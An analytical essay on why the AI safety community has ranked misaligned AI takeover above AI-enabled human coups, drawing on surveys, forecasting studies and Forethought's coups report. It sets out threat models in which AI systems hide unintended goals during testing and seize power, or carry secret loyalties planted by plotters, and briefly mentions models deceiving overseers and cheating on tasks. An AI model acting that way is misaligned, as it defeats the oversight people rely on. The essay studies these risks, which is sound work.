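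There may also be pressure to publish higher estimates. One forum commenter recalled that many people had dismissed longtermism as "mathematical blackmail", because it seemed to let the tiniest chance of extinction justify unlimited spending. Advocates then put more emphasis on the claim that the chance isn't tiny. This could have led some of them to raise their estimates, or just to mention ones they already held.

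A threshold can also stop people from changing their plans when their estimates fall. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a conversation with an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99 percent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working because of the remaining 1 percent. The story is second-hand and the researcher anonymous, so it doesn't show how common such advice is. The post agrees that "1% of huge is huge", but says people should notice when their top priority has become arguably a hundred times less important.

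The advice to keep working makes sense if the alternative is a problem with much lower stakes, but not if it is another existential risk. In the invented example above, the later chance of takeover was 10 percent. If it were 1 percent and everything else stayed the same, one more person would do a hundred times as much good working on coups as on takeover. A 1 percent chance of losing the future to takeover is terrible, but so is a 5 percent chance of losing it to a coup, and far fewer people are working on coups.

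The researcher's friends may have had a better point, that he was overconfident. A commenter on the post observed that alignment by default is a minority opinion. The author agreed that people should be considerably more uncertain than 99 percent once they take others' views into account, but still wanted the community to spread its bets and put a solid share of probability on alignment turning out easy. If the researcher should have put the chance of failure at 20 percent, his friends should have argued for that figure instead of asking only whether it was above 1 percent, which made the exact number seem unimportant.

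### When neglect really does raise the risk

Neglect can also be good evidence about probability. If few people work on a problem, it is more likely to go unsolved, so forecasters who know it is neglected should consider the resulting harm more likely.

An invented example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose the chance of takeover would be 30 percent if only 10 people worked on preventing it, and each doubling of the workforce removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Growing from 10 people to 1,000 takes between six and seven doublings, which reduces the risk to about 15 percent. That halves the probability, but it reduces the value of one more researcher by a factor of about 200. So neglect legitimately affects the estimate of risk, but it affects the case for joining the field far more.

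If research were more effective, so that each doubling halved the remaining risk, the same growth would reduce the probability from 30 percent to 0.3 percent. But anyone who believed that should also think the field's growth has nearly removed the danger.

This legitimate effect applies to every danger, including those that far fewer people now work on than alignment. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* applies it to deliberate harm, arguing that someone who gives misaligned AI a 15 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe tacitly assumes that humanity will first survive the harm people do with weaker AI. Yet investment in AI safety leans heavily toward alignment, so nobody has done the work that would justify this assumption.

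Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that people destroy civilisation with weaker systems. The chance of a later takeover is then 15 percent of the remaining 80, or 12 percent, which is only 38 percent of the combined risk. The 20 percent is invented, and a forecaster might defend a much lower figure by pointing to the work governments and biologists do against terrorism. But a forecaster who raises their estimate of takeover risk because so few people once worked on it should now also raise their estimates for the dangers that few people work on today.

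### What researchers say about their own reasons

People say that neglect is part of why they favour certain work. One commenter on the EA Forum explained how someone could rank AI safety first without thinking doom likely. They would need to believe that the chance of extinction from AI is above perhaps 0.1 percent, that no other extinction risk matches it in combined size and neglectedness, that the future would be astronomically valuable if humanity survived, and that safety work makes a real difference. The commenter thought that none of these assumptions was obvious but that many people in the community made them. In this argument, neglect is a reason to work on AI safety, but it doesn't affect the probability of extinction.

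Shah's work on misalignment also doesn't mean that he expects a catastrophe. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, he said that no argument had convinced him that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He found the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of effort, "which is why I work in the area I do". He also said that if he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be to work out how to speed up AI governance, because he expects AI to accelerate alignment research more easily than governance.

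People don't always switch to a problem they recognise as neglected. One alignment researcher wrote that a different problem seemed "really important and neglected", but that they and many colleagues didn't want to leave alignment to work on it. They would probably have switched for an unusually good opportunity, such as one where they expected to be ten times as productive as usual. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply go wherever the fewest others are working.

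No researcher appears to have said publicly that neglectedness raised their own probability of takeover. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* comes closest. Its author worried that many people had absorbed a feeling that solving alignment was overwhelmingly important, and admitted to "similar feelings in myself". The author attributed them partly to being "stuck in the 2014 or even 2020 vibe", when society had yet to recognize the danger. AI companies, experts and policymakers have since started to pay attention. This suggests that a sense of urgency from a time of neglect can persist after the neglect has eased, but the author was describing how important the problem feels and didn't mention any effect on its probability.

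The lack of forecasters admitting to this error is weak evidence that it is rare, because people who answer one question in place of another usually don't notice. Forecasters also seldom explain their numbers in enough detail for others to catch the mistake. *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* looked for expert comparisons of misuse and misalignment and found a survey with probabilities, but nothing that explained why the experts held their views. Researchers could test for the error by telling one randomly chosen group of forecasters that a problem is neglected and another group that it is crowded, while telling both that the staffing has almost no effect on the risk. If the first group still gave higher probabilities, neglect would be wrongly raising their estimates.

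### If human takeover is a tenth as bad

Advocates of work on other risks now also use neglectedness. When Davidson announced the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, he argued that even if takeover by humans were only a tenth as bad as takeover by AI, the case for working on coups would be strong because so few people do. Under the framework, a tenfold loss in importance would matter little if the field were much more than ten times as neglected.

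A commenter replied that this reasoning fails if a human takeover prevents an AI takeover, for instance by ending the race that makes AI dangerous. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy 100 units of value and a human takeover 10. If the chance of an AI takeover is 22 percent and a successful coup eliminates it, the coup destroys 10 units but prevents an expected loss of 22, so stopping the coup would make the future worse. A second commenter pointed out that the break-even point is a 10 percent chance of AI takeover, and thought most people who have studied the risk put it higher.

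If this objection is right, the argument fails even if the field is neglected. Neglectedness affects how much difference one more person makes, but not whether the difference is good or bad. If a field's work does harm, each newcomer does more harm when the field is short of staff.

The objection depends on two assumptions, and other participants challenged both. The first is that coups are as likely in worlds where AI would have taken over as in worlds where it wouldn't. One participant argued that someone who stages a coup with AI gives the systems an excellent chance to seize power for themselves. If the systems hand power to the human instead, alignment was probably going well and the risk of AI takeover was already low. If that risk was only 5 percent in such worlds, the coup loses 10 units and saves 5.

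The other assumption is that an AI takeover becomes very unlikely after a coup. A defender of the report's position expected reckless competition between countries to continue. Misaligned systems might also keep a human ruler in place as long as he was useful to them. A world that had failed to prevent a coup had probably also neglected basic precautions against misaligned AI. With the original 22 percent, the coup does more harm than good if the chance of a later AI takeover is still above about 13 percent.

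Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives reasons to doubt the premise that human takeover is less bad than AI takeover, although it acknowledges massive uncertainty about what future AI systems will value. If the two are equally bad, a coup can't improve matters even if it completely rules out an AI takeover, because it replaces a possible disaster with a certain one.

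The participants came closer to agreement about particular safeguards. Besides alignment audits, the defender of the report listed several that should reduce both risks, including protection against tampering with a model's weights and clear rules for what AI may do in government and the military. But the defender guessed that putting all advanced AI development into one central project would make a human takeover more likely and a misaligned one less likely. Anyone deciding whether to support such a project therefore has to estimate how much it changes each risk and how bad each outcome would be.

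## Skills, comparative advantage and self-selection

A neglected problem is a good choice only for someone who can do something about it. When the AI safety field was smaller, most of its members did technical research, so they presumably knew how to program or do mathematics. Those skills gave them a reason to work on alignment, however likely they thought misaligned takeover was. It is harder to tell whether their skills also affected how likely they thought it was.

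### A programmer and a lawyer

A person's *comparative advantage* is the work in which she most outperforms others, or falls least short of them. In an invented example, Ana, a programmer, could run 12 useful alignment experiments or write 6 useful reviews of the laws on military AI in a year. Ben, a lawyer, could run 2 experiments or write 4 reviews, so Ana is better at both. If each of them splits the year evenly, they produce 7 experiments and 5 reviews. If Ben only writes reviews and Ana spends ten months on experiments and two on reviews, they produce 10 experiments and the same 5 reviews.

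They gain three experiments because Ana gives up two experiments to write a review, while Ben gives up only half of one. As long as a review is worth more than half an experiment and less than two, the best plan is for Ana to do only experiments and Ben only reviews. Ana could therefore think coups are somewhat more likely than takeovers, value reviews more for that reason, and still be right to do only experiments.

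A field full of mathematicians and programmers may likewise be right to work on alignment and leave coups to lawyers, soldiers and historians, but only if those people actually work on them. If Ben takes a job in tax law, nobody writes reviews, and Ana's first review may be worth far more than her twelfth experiment. Only a few dozen people work on AI-driven power concentration, so the AI safety community's situation looks more like Ana's without Ben.

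Skills also change. Ana could learn military law in a few years, and a funder could hire Ben tomorrow. So comparative advantage explains what a researcher does this year much better than what a funder pays for over a decade, because over that time the field's own hiring partly determines which skills it has.

The 2025 count of safety organisations gives a rough picture of those skills. Of about 620 technical staff, about 120 worked in ten active interpretability groups, 100 in three organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and ten in two groups categorised as interdisciplinary research. Governance has grown quickly, though. About 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed it as a field of interest in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025. The count doesn't record what anyone studied, so it can't show how many policy researchers are former programmers.

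### How skills could affect estimates

Skills could influence beliefs through who joins the field, through which problems look solvable, and through what people see at work every day.

Among people who can do alignment research, those who think AI is dangerous have more reason to choose it. Worried people may therefore be overrepresented in the field even if nobody becomes more worried after joining.

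People think more about problems they believe they can solve. A programmer can plan an experiment on hidden goals in an afternoon, but she may have no idea how to stop a general from seizing power with obedient robots. If she stops thinking about that risk, she may never revise her initial low estimate of it. But believing that alignment is solvable should also lower her estimate of misaligned takeover, because people are then more likely to prevent it. So this habit would distort her choice of work more reliably than her probability estimates.

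Daily work makes examples of some dangers easy to recall, such as deception for someone who reads transcripts of models deceiving their overseers, or coups for a historian who studies them. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

The slight tilt in the 2020 survey, in which technical and policy researchers each worried more about the dangers closest to their own work, may be an example. A generous estimate of the gap in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* is that technical people gave 15 percent to each of the three takeover scenarios and policy people gave 10. On those figures, the field's average for the three scenarios combined would have fallen by only about three points, from 41 percent to 38, as technical people went from three quarters of the field at the start of 2023 to 55 percent by 2025.

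*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* found that most respondents had lowered their estimates for the single-superintelligence scenario, the one their colleagues discussed most. That fits poorly with the idea that takeover gets the most weight because it is vivid. But every respondent had already chosen to work on AI risk, so comparing two groups of them can't show how they differ from people who never joined the field.

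### What a threshold for joining does to the average

Self-selection can produce a large difference without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a population of people who could do safety work have all thought honestly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their estimates centre on 10 percent. Because probabilities can't fall below zero, the spread is easier to describe in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). At 10 percent the log-odds are ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or −2.20. If the log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of the population give estimates between 4 and 23 percent.

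Now let only people above 20 percent join. The log-odds of 20 percent are −1.39, which is 0.81 standard deviations above the centre, and about 21 percent of the population clear that bar. For the part of a bell curve above a cutoff *z*, the average lies

φ(*z*) ÷ (1 − Φ(*z*))

standard deviations above the centre, where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the fraction of the curve below it. With *z* at 0.81, this comes to 1.38. The members' average log-odds are therefore −2.20 + 1.38, or −0.82, which corresponds to a probability of about 31 percent.

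| People join if their estimate is above | Share of the population that joins | Members' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 21% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 59% |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind, yet a survey of only the members would still give three times the population's figure. Nearly everyone the members work with would also be as worried as they are. That agreement should reassure them very little, because people who disagreed would be working elsewhere.

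The threshold raises the estimate of total risk, but it needn't change how people divide that risk among dangers. If everyone in the population thinks half of the risk comes from takeover, the members will think so too. The division changes only if people join because they fear takeover in particular. This is plausible, since someone who is convinced by *Superintelligence* has a reason to apply, while someone who mainly fears dictators may look elsewhere.

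Using the same numbers, suppose people estimate the risks of takeover and coups separately, both sets of estimates centre on 10 percent with the same spread, and people join only if they put takeover above 20 percent. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, members average 31 percent for takeover and 10 percent for coups, so takeover makes up 75 percent of the combined risk, compared with 50 percent in the population. If the correlation is 0.5, the average for coups rises to 18 percent and takeover's share falls to 63 percent. If the correlation is perfect, the share stays at 50 percent. So anyone who attributes the weight on takeover to self-selection needs evidence that people with other fears stay away.

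### Knowing the arguments and believing them

People who specialise in speculating about AI have long given higher estimates of existential risk than engineers. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* recounts a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and similar fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20 percent, while technical AI researchers put it at about 7 percent. The gap is 1.2 in log-odds, slightly less than a 20 percent threshold for joining would produce. People who thought the question silly may also have ignored the survey.

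Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether such gaps are related to what people know. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He wrote to 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how far they agreed with nine statements. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that power helps with almost any goal. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

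The differences between professions were much larger. In this table, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, and AGI means AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
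| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last row is surprising because self-preservation drives are part of the theory behind misaligned takeover, yet safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect them. They differed far more on how soon AGI would arrive and whether people could switch off a bad system. Doubting that people could do so is a reason to worry about takeover, but expecting AGI soon is also a reason to worry about coups. If these answers reflect why people joined the field, only some of their reasons support prioritising takeover over other dangers.

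Safety researchers were also a very small group, at 9.3 percent of respondents, and most came from one Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's work. All their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. They may still account for most of the correlation, which would then mainly reflect their familiarity with their own field's terms. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale for knowledge of instrumental convergence, which is a guess, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18.

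Field thought that scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. An economics paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), went further and cited him as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety ideas. The correlation between familiarity and concern doesn't show this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only one part of the survey could separate cause from effect, an experiment in which each respondent read a short, randomly chosen text. Three texts warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Views hardly changed, and Field couldn't establish that any text had an effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and nobody should expect five minutes of reading to change views as much as a fellowship does.

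Longer exposure to the arguments had more effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and matched 89 people's answers from before and after. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book he discussed, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience.

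| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

So newcomers learned something, or at least became more worried. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, which is too few to show a trend. The setting may have exaggerated the effect, since people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously.

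The answers from before the talk are better evidence about selection. The median was already about 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent. Much of that gap probably comes from who attends an evening event about a book with that title, although Kestin and Soares also asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a lot in the meantime. Within this audience, which had selected itself by interest, people who knew the topic well gave no higher estimates before the talk than people who knew little. We would expect this if Field's correlation came mainly from worried people reading more, but a survey of 89 people at one lecture can't establish that.

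### Eighty hours of argument

If sceptics simply hadn't understood the case for AI risk, a long and careful discussion should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism recommended the worried participants, who were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, and the other two were domain experts.

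The sceptics and the concerned spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the discussion.

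Eighty hours is far more than most people spend on an introductory course, so lack of exposure can't explain why these sceptics remained unconvinced. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics.

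The concerned gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. This difference could connect skills with beliefs, because mathematicians and programmers learn to trust long chains of reasoning. A proof with forty steps is sound if every step is. Long chains are less reliable in forecasting because the steps are uncertain. If six steps each have a 90 percent chance of being right, all six will be right only about half the time.

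This taste would favour takeover over other dangers, as it must if self-selection is to explain why the field gives takeover the most weight. A forecaster estimating the risk of a coup can start by counting the hundreds that have happened, but no AI has ever taken over a country, so the case for expecting it depends on theory. A field that attracts people who trust theory should therefore give takeover more weight than a field of superforecasters or historians would, even if everyone had read the same books.

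Nobody has tested this directly. The collaboration didn't ask participants to divide the risk between AI takeover and human misuse. One reader of the results objected that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only for an idea they're attached to, so we can't speak of a general difference in outlook until someone checks whether they trust such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence all favors continuity. On that view, people's style of argument comes from the conclusion they're defending, not from their training.

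Both groups also said they would learn a great deal about the risk from finding out whether their peers would change their minds over the coming years. That is sensible if the peers are well informed, but it also means that who a person's peers are can affect her estimate even when she evaluates arguments carefully.

### The reply from expertise

Defenders of the field can accept all of this and answer that experts in other fields select themselves in the same way. Volcanologists probably worry about volcanoes more than other people do, and perhaps the most worried students were the keenest to study them, but people don't generally conclude that volcanologists exaggerate. People may have joined AI safety because they understood a good argument that others hadn't yet followed.

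A second invented population shows how strong this reply is. Half of its members have understood a sound argument and put the risk at 30 percent. The other half haven't come across the argument and put it at 3 percent. Averaging their log-odds again gives about 10 percent. If only those who understood the argument join the field, the field's average is 30 percent, almost the same as in the bell-curve example. Here the field's members are right and everyone else is wrong, whereas in the bell-curve example they may just be the people who happened to overestimate the risk. An observer who knows only the population's average and the field's average can't tell which of the two populations she is looking at.

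The evidence so far supports a modest version of this reply. Newcomers at Harvard became more worried after hearing the case, so some of the concern comes from the arguments. But the superforecasters understood the arguments and weren't persuaded, so understanding them isn't enough to cause concern. Concern may also depend on a certain attitude to theory, and researchers can't tell whether that attitude makes forecasts better or worse until more of the forecasts can be checked.

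The reply is weaker as a defence of giving takeover more weight than other dangers. Someone who has mastered the argument for misaligned takeover is an expert on only one side of that comparison. Judging whether takeover is likelier than a coup also requires knowing how coups succeed and what keeps armies united, and few people in AI safety know both subjects well. Field found that concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than other respondents.

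A broader panel ranked risks differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from many countries to rate 24 risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information.

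AI that pursues unintended goals isn't listed separately among the five risks, but the entry for dangerous capabilities covers harm from both misaligned systems and malicious people. The experts gave that entry a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. But Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control. Someone who expects a takeover in 2040 could also agree with all of the panel's ratings. The study therefore shows that people outside the safety community also consider centralised power a serious risk, but not that they would give takeover a smaller share of existential risk than the community does.

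### Estimates before and after entry

Asking newcomers for their estimates before they enter the field and again later would help to detect deference and could also separate selection from learning. Training programmes could do this cheaply, provided they also followed the applicants they rejected. Applicants who narrowly miss a place resemble those who narrowly get one, so if their estimates later diverge, the difference probably comes from working in the field.

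If selection explains the weighting, applicants will already give takeover more weight than students on the same university courses who never applied, and later work will change their views little. If people learn the arguments and find them convincing, their estimates of takeover should rise during the first months of study, including among rejected applicants who read the same material. If vividness explains it, people should come to fear whichever danger they ended up working on more, such as takeover for applicants who went to a mentor studying hidden goals and coups for those who went to a policy institute.

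A rise during study would show that the arguments persuade people, but not that the arguments are sound. The survey would also have to follow people who leave. If five members of a group put the risk at 40 percent and five put it at 20, the average is 30. If three of the less worried members then lose interest and leave, the average rises to 34 percent although nobody has changed their mind. At the Harvard event, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey didn't complete the second about an hour later. Over several years a field would lose many more, perhaps including most of those who had stopped believing in the danger.

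## The turn to human power concentration as a test

No one has yet used repeated surveys to follow people into and out of the AI safety field, so the nearest thing to a test is a change in what its members say they care about. In 2023 very few members worked on the danger that humans would use AI to seize power. By 2026 many leading figures were saying it might matter as much as misaligned takeover. We would expect this change to look different if the earlier emphasis on misaligned takeover came from the evidence than if it came from the founding texts or from neglectedness.

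### What to look for

Each explanation of the weighting predicts a different kind of change. An inherited weighting should hardly change, except that under the copying model, people who defer to respected colleagues will change their weighting quickly if those colleagues do so first.

| If the weighting comes from | Estimates should | Effort should |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Change after relevant events | Follow the estimates, at least roughly |
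| Inheritance | Hardly change, unless admired people change first | Hardly change |
| Neglectedness | Stay about the same | Move toward the emptier problem |
| Skills and prior views | Change as the membership changes | Move toward work that suits the members |

### From the OpenAI board crisis to the 2026 surveys

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal authority over the company, and its stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already promised to avoid uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power, but people in AI safety had now watched a formal check on an AI company fail in less than a week. The staff had decided the outcome by threatening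 to leave, and that threat would carry little weight at a company where AI systems did most of the work.

Seventeen months later, on 15 April 2025, Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They considered AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and described three ways in which it would make coups easier:

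- *Singular loyalty.* Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone could build a hidden allegiance into an AI system, which then passes it on to the systems it helps to design.
- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

When Davidson announced the report, he called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". 80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem in the same month. A short early version, *AI-enabled power grabs*, relied largely on the coups report and described power grabs by AI developers, soldiers and politicians. Hadshar's longer version, from December 2025, also covers economic forces and the loss of people's ability to understand what is happening, but it still calls takeover by power-seeking AI the organisation's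 "top rated problem". 80,000 Hours' list of core problems in July 2026 had power-seeking AI first and extreme power concentration second, ahead of engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Catastrophic AI misuse was in a separate group of "emerging priorities".

In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, an interview released on 17 July 2025, Davidson guessed that the probability of a coup in the United States over the next 30 years was "10% or something". The same figure appears in the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. Without AI, he would have said around 2 percent based on existing political trends, so AI accounts for about four fifths of his total. His main reasons were that he expected AI to improve quickly, that Washington had no interest in regulating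 AI companies, and that the country was doing a poor job of constraining its president.

This 10 percent shouldn't be combined with somebody else's estimate of AI takeover to work out each one's share of the total risk, because a coup in one country might not spread or last, and the figure was a spoken guess. Within the 30 years, Davidson expects the danger to rise as AI takes over more work, then fall to almost nothing if governments and armies end up with AI systems that reliably refuse to help with coups.

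In an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson ranked coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance, but he thought an extra person's work on coups was worth more once he took neglectedness into account. He also ranked coups above terrorism with AI-designed germs, though he said he hadn't thought about that comparison in depth. His reason was that many people want more power and some of them will control powerful AI, whereas hardly anyone wants to kill everybody and almost everyone with power wants to stop those who do.

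In February 2026, leaders of work on existential risk met at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event. The organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 allowed them to publish their answers. Of these, 43 wanted the community to put more or much more effort into preventing human takeover with AI. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78 for human takeover and −0.14 for misaligned takeover.

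William MacAskill ran his own survey at the summit. The 16 respondents ranked nine areas, and he combined their rankings with a points system. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents were probably not typical.

Neither survey asked how likely a coup was compared with a misaligned takeover. MacAskill told people to imagine assigning someone highly capable who could work productively in any area. This removes differences in skill from the comparison but not differences in neglectedness. The larger survey asked about effort "on the current margin", which also gives people a reason to consider how many others already work on each problem. Its only question about the size of the risk was about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before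 2100. The median answer was 25 percent, and the question didn't separate rule by AI from other causes. Someone whose probability estimates hadn't changed since 2020 could therefore have put power concentration first in both surveys.

### The two threat models side by side

Davidson presented coups and takeovers as almost the same story. This comparison combines his outline with details from the report.

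| Step | Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | People build AI that surpasses them at strategy, weapons design and hacking | The same |
| Lead | The AI systems can outmatch anyone who opposes them | A small group controls systems that can do so |
| Goals | Training leaves the systems with goals nobody intended | The group makes the systems loyal to itself |
| Testing | The systems hide their goals | The systems hide their loyalty, or the law lets them obey the group |
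| Seizure | The systems take power for themselves | The systems take power for the group |
| Afterwards | Humans can't regain control | The rulers no longer need human supporters |

The seizure might require little force. Davidson told AXRP about Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals have agreed. A minority can win this way even if most of the army would rather keep the old government, because nobody knows what the others think. Davidson thought it would be enough for a tenth of a country's military AI to secretly obey a plotter if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

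Much of this comes from the founding texts. Bostrom's singleton, a world order with one agent at the top, could always have been a human dictatorship, and he considered what people might do with a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought describes how a coup could lead to the same result. If rapid progress made one country dominant, whoever seized that country could control the rest of the world, then use AI to keep pursuing their goals indefinitely. 80,000 Hours argues that the problem is large partly because some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let humans do it.

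Singular loyalty is even less like the old picture, because a president could exploit it without a superhuman strategist. In a scenario Davidson described on AXRP, tension with China pushes the US army to deploy robots in a hurry, and the president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Critics point out that he could use them for a coup, but he has enough supporters to get his way. He can then ignore the courts and send the robots to clear away protesters. Davidson thought such a robot army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text forbids it.

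This scenario still requires advanced robots, but it doesn't require one AI project to leave all the others behind. As evidence for it, Davidson pointed to Hungary and Venezuela, where elected leaders removed the checks on their power one at a time, while the case for misaligned takeover has relied more on theories about what artificial minds would want. Qureshi reports that Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy.

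So the turn was partly a variation on the old fear and partly a break with it. We would expect the stories of AI takeover and human takeover to have some resemblance even if nobody had read Bostrom, because anyone who expects AI to surpass humans at strategy and war should see that either the AI or its owners might take advantage of it. Someone who favours the inheritance explanation could still say that the community mostly replaced the AI villain with a human one, and that this is why power concentration rose up its list when misuse by terrorists did not. But Davidson worries less about terrorists because few people want everyone dead, and that reason doesn't depend on how closely a danger resembles the founding story.

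People with technical skills can work on preventing coups too. Davidson proposed contests in which one team trains a secret loyalty into a model and another tries to find it, perhaps after seeing the training data. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that he didn't think any outside testing organisation was working on this. If skills drove the turn, we'd expect people to ask for this sort of work. Yet when the February survey asked which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical safety research, although each person could pick three. Advocacy and government policy were near the top. The leaders surveyed may have been thinking about whom to recruit rather than what they would do themselves, but they weren't simply asking for more people like the field's existing technical staff.

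### Reasons for the shift and mere causes

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), Michelle Hutchinson, who has worked at 80,000 Hours, tried to find out whether the turn was justified. She had noticed that people who care about the very long-term future were giving more priority to dangers that humanity would survive, especially power concentration. She asked people why, then separated developments that would justify the shift from those that might only have caused it.

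One possible justification is that alignment looks easier than it did. Ten years earlier, it seemed possible that AI systems wouldn't understand human goals at all. Language models can now work out what people want from a short, vague request. When their aims differ from their users', the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to finish a task. This should somewhat lower estimates of the probability of misaligned takeover, but a system can understand people's goals without sharing them. Attendees at the February summit still disagreed about how well alignment was going, and some thought the flaws in current models would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones.

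Hutchinson added that more people now work on alignment, so one more person may be less useful. She lists this alongside evidence about the danger. It's a good reason to work on something else, but it's an argument from neglectedness.

The speed of progress matters too. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to plan how to capture it, while if it took many decades, governments could adapt. Hutchinson thought progress had been continuous and "medium-fast", which gives ambitious people time to plan but may not give institutions enough time to stop them. Her remaining reason was that the US government opposed AI safety laws and respected the separation of powers less than people had expected.

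In the founding argument's terms, good news about alignment lowers *m*, the chance that the leading system takes control for itself. Bad news about governments raises *b*, the chance that the people in charge of an obedient system use it to ruin the future. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* falls from 50 to 30 percent and *b* rises from 10 to 20 percent. Takeover's share of the combined risk then falls from 91 to 68 percent. That large shift would justify much more work on power concentration, but takeover remains the bigger danger.

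The timing fits these reasons only loosely. In the late 2010s, several researchers stopped relying on a sudden jump in capabilities, and in late 2022 ChatGPT showed millions of people that a model could follow vague instructions. Neither development quickly produced a large movement on power concentration. The coups report appeared three months after Donald Trump began his second term, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had presumably started work on it before most of the political events that now worry people. We'd expect a delay of several years if an inherited picture made people slow to see what the evidence implied. But the implications may also have been hard to work out, and someone had to describe how an AI-enabled coup would happen before others could judge how likely it was.

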